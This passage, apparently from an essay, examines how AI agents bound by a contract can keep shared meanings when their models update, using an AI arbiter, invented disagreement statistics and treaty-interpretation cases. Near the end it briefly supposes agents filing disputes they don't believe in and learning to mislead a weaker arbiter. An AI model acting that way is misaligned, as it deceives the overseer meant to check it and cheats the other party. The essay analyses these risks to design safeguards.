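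If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must contain enough information to determine it. Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two chunks, and the temperature shows up in both, so his latent must contain the temperature. The reverse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her latent can be determined from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

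The result also holds approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches almost always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Once she has seen one batch, the other batch's result has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty left, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

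Some facts about security incidents probably come close to meeting the conditions. If an intruder uses one stolen password on two servers, both logs show it, and an investigator who already knows about the intruder and the password may learn little more about one log from reading the other. A, B and J should then all be able to recognise that the break-ins had a common source.

But A and B both already know that there was one password and that there were three servers. They disagree about which number "distinct" refers to, and the theorem can't resolve that. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

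Other contract terms do not meet the conditions. Whether a login was "authorised" may depend on a letter in one manager's files, so nobody could work it out from either server's log. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An updated A may also no longer make the same predictions as B, for instance because the update added information about newer methods of attack.

The theorem suggests a way to write terms that are more likely to keep their meaning after an update. "Stolen password" would probably change less than "distinct incident", though B may not want to charge per stolen password.

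### Measuring who gets the surprise

A and B can measure how far the problem has moved. Let D(X,Y) be the number of test cases, out of 100, on which readers X and Y give different answers. Each case is a report, and the readers decide whether B may bill for it separately. Suppose that after A's update, D(A,B) = 14, D(A,J) = 13 and D(B,J) = 3.

Since the answers are yes or no, three readers can't give three different answers. Whenever they disagree, one of them is alone against the other two:

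A alone = (D(A,B) + D(A,J) − D(B,J)) / 2 = (14 + 13 − 3) / 2 = 12

B alone = (D(A,B) + D(B,J) − D(A,J)) / 2 = (14 + 3 − 13) / 2 = 2

J alone = (D(A,J) + D(B,J) − D(A,B)) / 2 = (13 + 3 − 14) / 2 = 1

J settles all 14 disputes, ruling for B in 12 and for A in two, so most of the surprises fall on A. J also disagrees with both parties in one more case, but nobody asks it because A and B agree. On 1,000 reports, B would get $1,200 of the disputed $1,400 and A would keep $200.

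A and B can't tell from these numbers alone whether that is fair. If J still applies the meaning at signing, the cost falls on the party whose concepts changed, and B gets roughly the price it agreed to. But J would produce the same numbers if it had learned its concept of "distinct" from B's sales material. To tell which is the case, A and B need the reference cases or A's old answers to the same test.

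The results look different if J changes too. The table uses invented figures for four situations.

| Situation | D(A,B) | D(A,J) | D(B,J) | Disputes B wins | Disputes A wins | J alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only A has changed | 14 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| J has changed in the same way as A | 14 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| J has changed in a different way | 14 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

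When J changes in the same way as A, B loses 12 of the 14 disputes, although B's own concepts have not changed since signing. B agreed to an arbiter partly to protect itself against a change in A, but the arbiter didn't protect it because J changed too. This could easily happen if A and J run on models from the same developer and both update.

When J changes in a different way, it splits the disputes evenly, but it now disagrees with both parties in nine cases. In each of those cases, the party that J's reading favours could file a dispute it doesn't believe in and win, so a drifting arbiter can create disputes as well as settle them.

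All of these figures have a margin of error. With 100 randomly drawn cases, a measured difference of 14% is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 22%, and a measured 3% with about 1% to 8%.

A can avoid most of the surprise by asking J in advance. Sending J all 1,000 reports as they arrive would cost $20 at two cents a ruling, and A would no longer have to predict J's answers with its own changed concepts. A should submit B's original reports, because a summary by A might already describe three break-ins as one.

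New kinds of incident are harder. Attackers might start using software agents that copy themselves from one company to the next, with each copy choosing its own targets. In 20 such cases, A and B might differ on eight, A and J on nine, and B and J on seven. A and B would then dispute 40% of cases, up from 14%. J would rule for B in five of the disputed cases and for A in three, but there are no stored answers to check these rulings against.

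If the principals have kept the models they used at signing, they could ask those models about the new cases. If the old models agree, their answers are some evidence of how the parties would have applied the word at signing, but if they differ, the parties may never have shared a meaning.

Hart explains that people who make rules can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in every case. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet hasn't decided whether to sacrifice some of that quiet for children with electric toy cars. Whoever rules on the toy cars has to make that choice. A and B may therefore prefer to negotiate over new kinds of incident themselves and leave J to decide only about the reports B has already delivered.

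### The meaning at signing or the meaning today

If two agents want the meaning of a word to change over time, a change in the arbiter's rulings may be an error or what they asked for. International judges have had to decide when old words should take on new meanings.

An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of Nicaragua's San Juan River "con objetos de comercio". In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice decided what those words covered. Nicaragua read "objetos" as articles of trade, which would have excluded boats carrying tourists, while Costa Rica read it as purposes.

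The court agreed with Costa Rica, mainly because the rest of the sentence made no sense under Nicaragua's reading. It also relied on evidence from the period. An earlier treaty, signed in 1857 but never ratified, had used a different phrase for goods, and in 1887 both countries had translated the disputed words as "for the purposes of commerce".

The court instead gave "comercio" its present meaning. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word had covered only trade in goods. The court replied that even if this was true, Costa Rica could now carry paying passengers, including tourists, because carrying people for profit is commerce today. The right generally didn't cover Costa Rica's police boats, since they weren't engaged in commerce.

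The court presumes that a term's meaning should evolve if the term is generic, such as a word for a whole class of activity, and the treaty lasts a very long time or has no end date. The parties must have known that such a word's meaning could change, so the court assumes they accepted this when they signed. It also cited cases where it had kept a term's original meaning, such as "dispute" in an 1836 treaty.

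By this test, "distinct" should keep the meaning it had at signing, because A and B agreed on a short deal for 1,000 reports. "Known malware" in a three-year agreement is a better candidate for an evolving meaning. Although three years is short for a treaty, a list of malware can change a lot in that time.

The WTO Appellate Body had taken a similar approach in 1998, in US–Shrimp. The United States restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, and defended this under a 1940s trade rule on conserving "exhaustible natural resources". India, Pakistan and Thailand argued that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals, and noted that the drafters had mentioned manganese. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that the term "natural resources" was "by definition, evolutionary" and citing later environmental agreements that covered living resources.

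Gokhale (2025) objects that the Appellate Body gave no test for which terms are generic, so a party could argue that any term evolves. The same problem would be serious for A and B, because if J can decide for itself which words evolve, it can apply any change in its own concepts to the parties and call it evolution.

But part of the ruling didn't need the meaning of "exhaustible" to evolve. The Appellate Body also pointed out that, as biology shows, living species can die out, so turtles are exhaustible in the ordinary sense. In that argument, the only change is that people know more about turtles.

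A newer version of J might likewise work out from the logs that two apparent intruders were the same person. A and B should welcome such a correction even if they have fixed the meaning of "distinct". They could require J to state its findings of fact separately from its reading of "distinct", so that they can see which has changed.

If the agents want a term's meaning to change over time, they need to name something outside the arbiter, J, that the meaning follows, such as a published malware list. Otherwise, they couldn't tell the changes they wanted from drift in J.

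### An arbiter that knows less than the parties

A pinned arbiter will fall behind, and by the third year of an agreement A and B may both run on much stronger models than J. This won't matter in many disputes, because checking whether an agent did something can take less skill than doing it. An old model may even have an advantage when the question is what a word meant at signing, because its concepts date from that time.

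Even a mediocre arbiter can be useful. Suppose that under the meaning at signing, B should win 120 of the 140 disputed reports, and that J gets each one right 80% of the time. J would award B about 100 reports (96 of the 120, plus 4 of the 20 that A should win), which is $200 too little. If A's updated model decided alone, B would lose the $1,200 it is owed. If B decided alone, it would win all 140 reports and receive $200 too much. Letting B decide works as well as using J in this example, but only because A's concepts were the ones that changed, which nobody could have known at signing.

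A weak arbiter is more dangerous when it can't represent the case at all. In de Blanc's corridor, an arbiter whose model still had four cells would have to assign the middle cell to one half or the other, and it couldn't detect that it was guessing. A and B can reduce this risk by asking J narrower questions, such as how many passwords the intruders used. One party's agent could describe a new kind of incident in terms that J can process, and the other's could check the description. If the agents can't agree on a description, the case should go to a person or a stronger model.

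The parties may also learn to mislead a weaker arbiter. If A and B are equally strong, each can expose the other's tricks, although J still has to understand the explanation. If only B is much stronger than J, A may not notice B's tricks either. The clause could therefore let A hire a stronger model to check B's statements.

### When the objection holds

An arbiter reduces drift only if it changes less than the parties do. It often can, because A's principal replaces A's model to make A better at searching, negotiating and writing, while the arbiter, J, only has to settle disputed terms. The principals can't stop A and B from drifting without giving up those improvements, but they can ask for J to be kept the same.

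The parties can check whether J's reading has drifted by having it repeat the 100 test cases it answered at signing. In the example, A's answers must have changed on at least 12 cases, since its disagreement with B rose from 2 to 14. If J's answers have changed on only two, J is a much steadier guide than A to what the parties agreed, but if they have changed on 15, the parties have no reason to trust J more than A.

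The objection therefore fails when the arbiter is pinned and still gives the agreed answers to the reference cases, as long as the new case resembles them. A may still lose 12 of 14 disputes, but under a meaning it accepted. Making J's ruling final ends the regress.

The objection succeeds if J is updated without a test, or if a word's meaning evolves and nothing outside J controls how. It also succeeds for incidents that nobody had imagined at signing. In those cases, even an arbiter that never changes has no earlier agreement to preserve, so A and B would be relying on it to make a choice for them.
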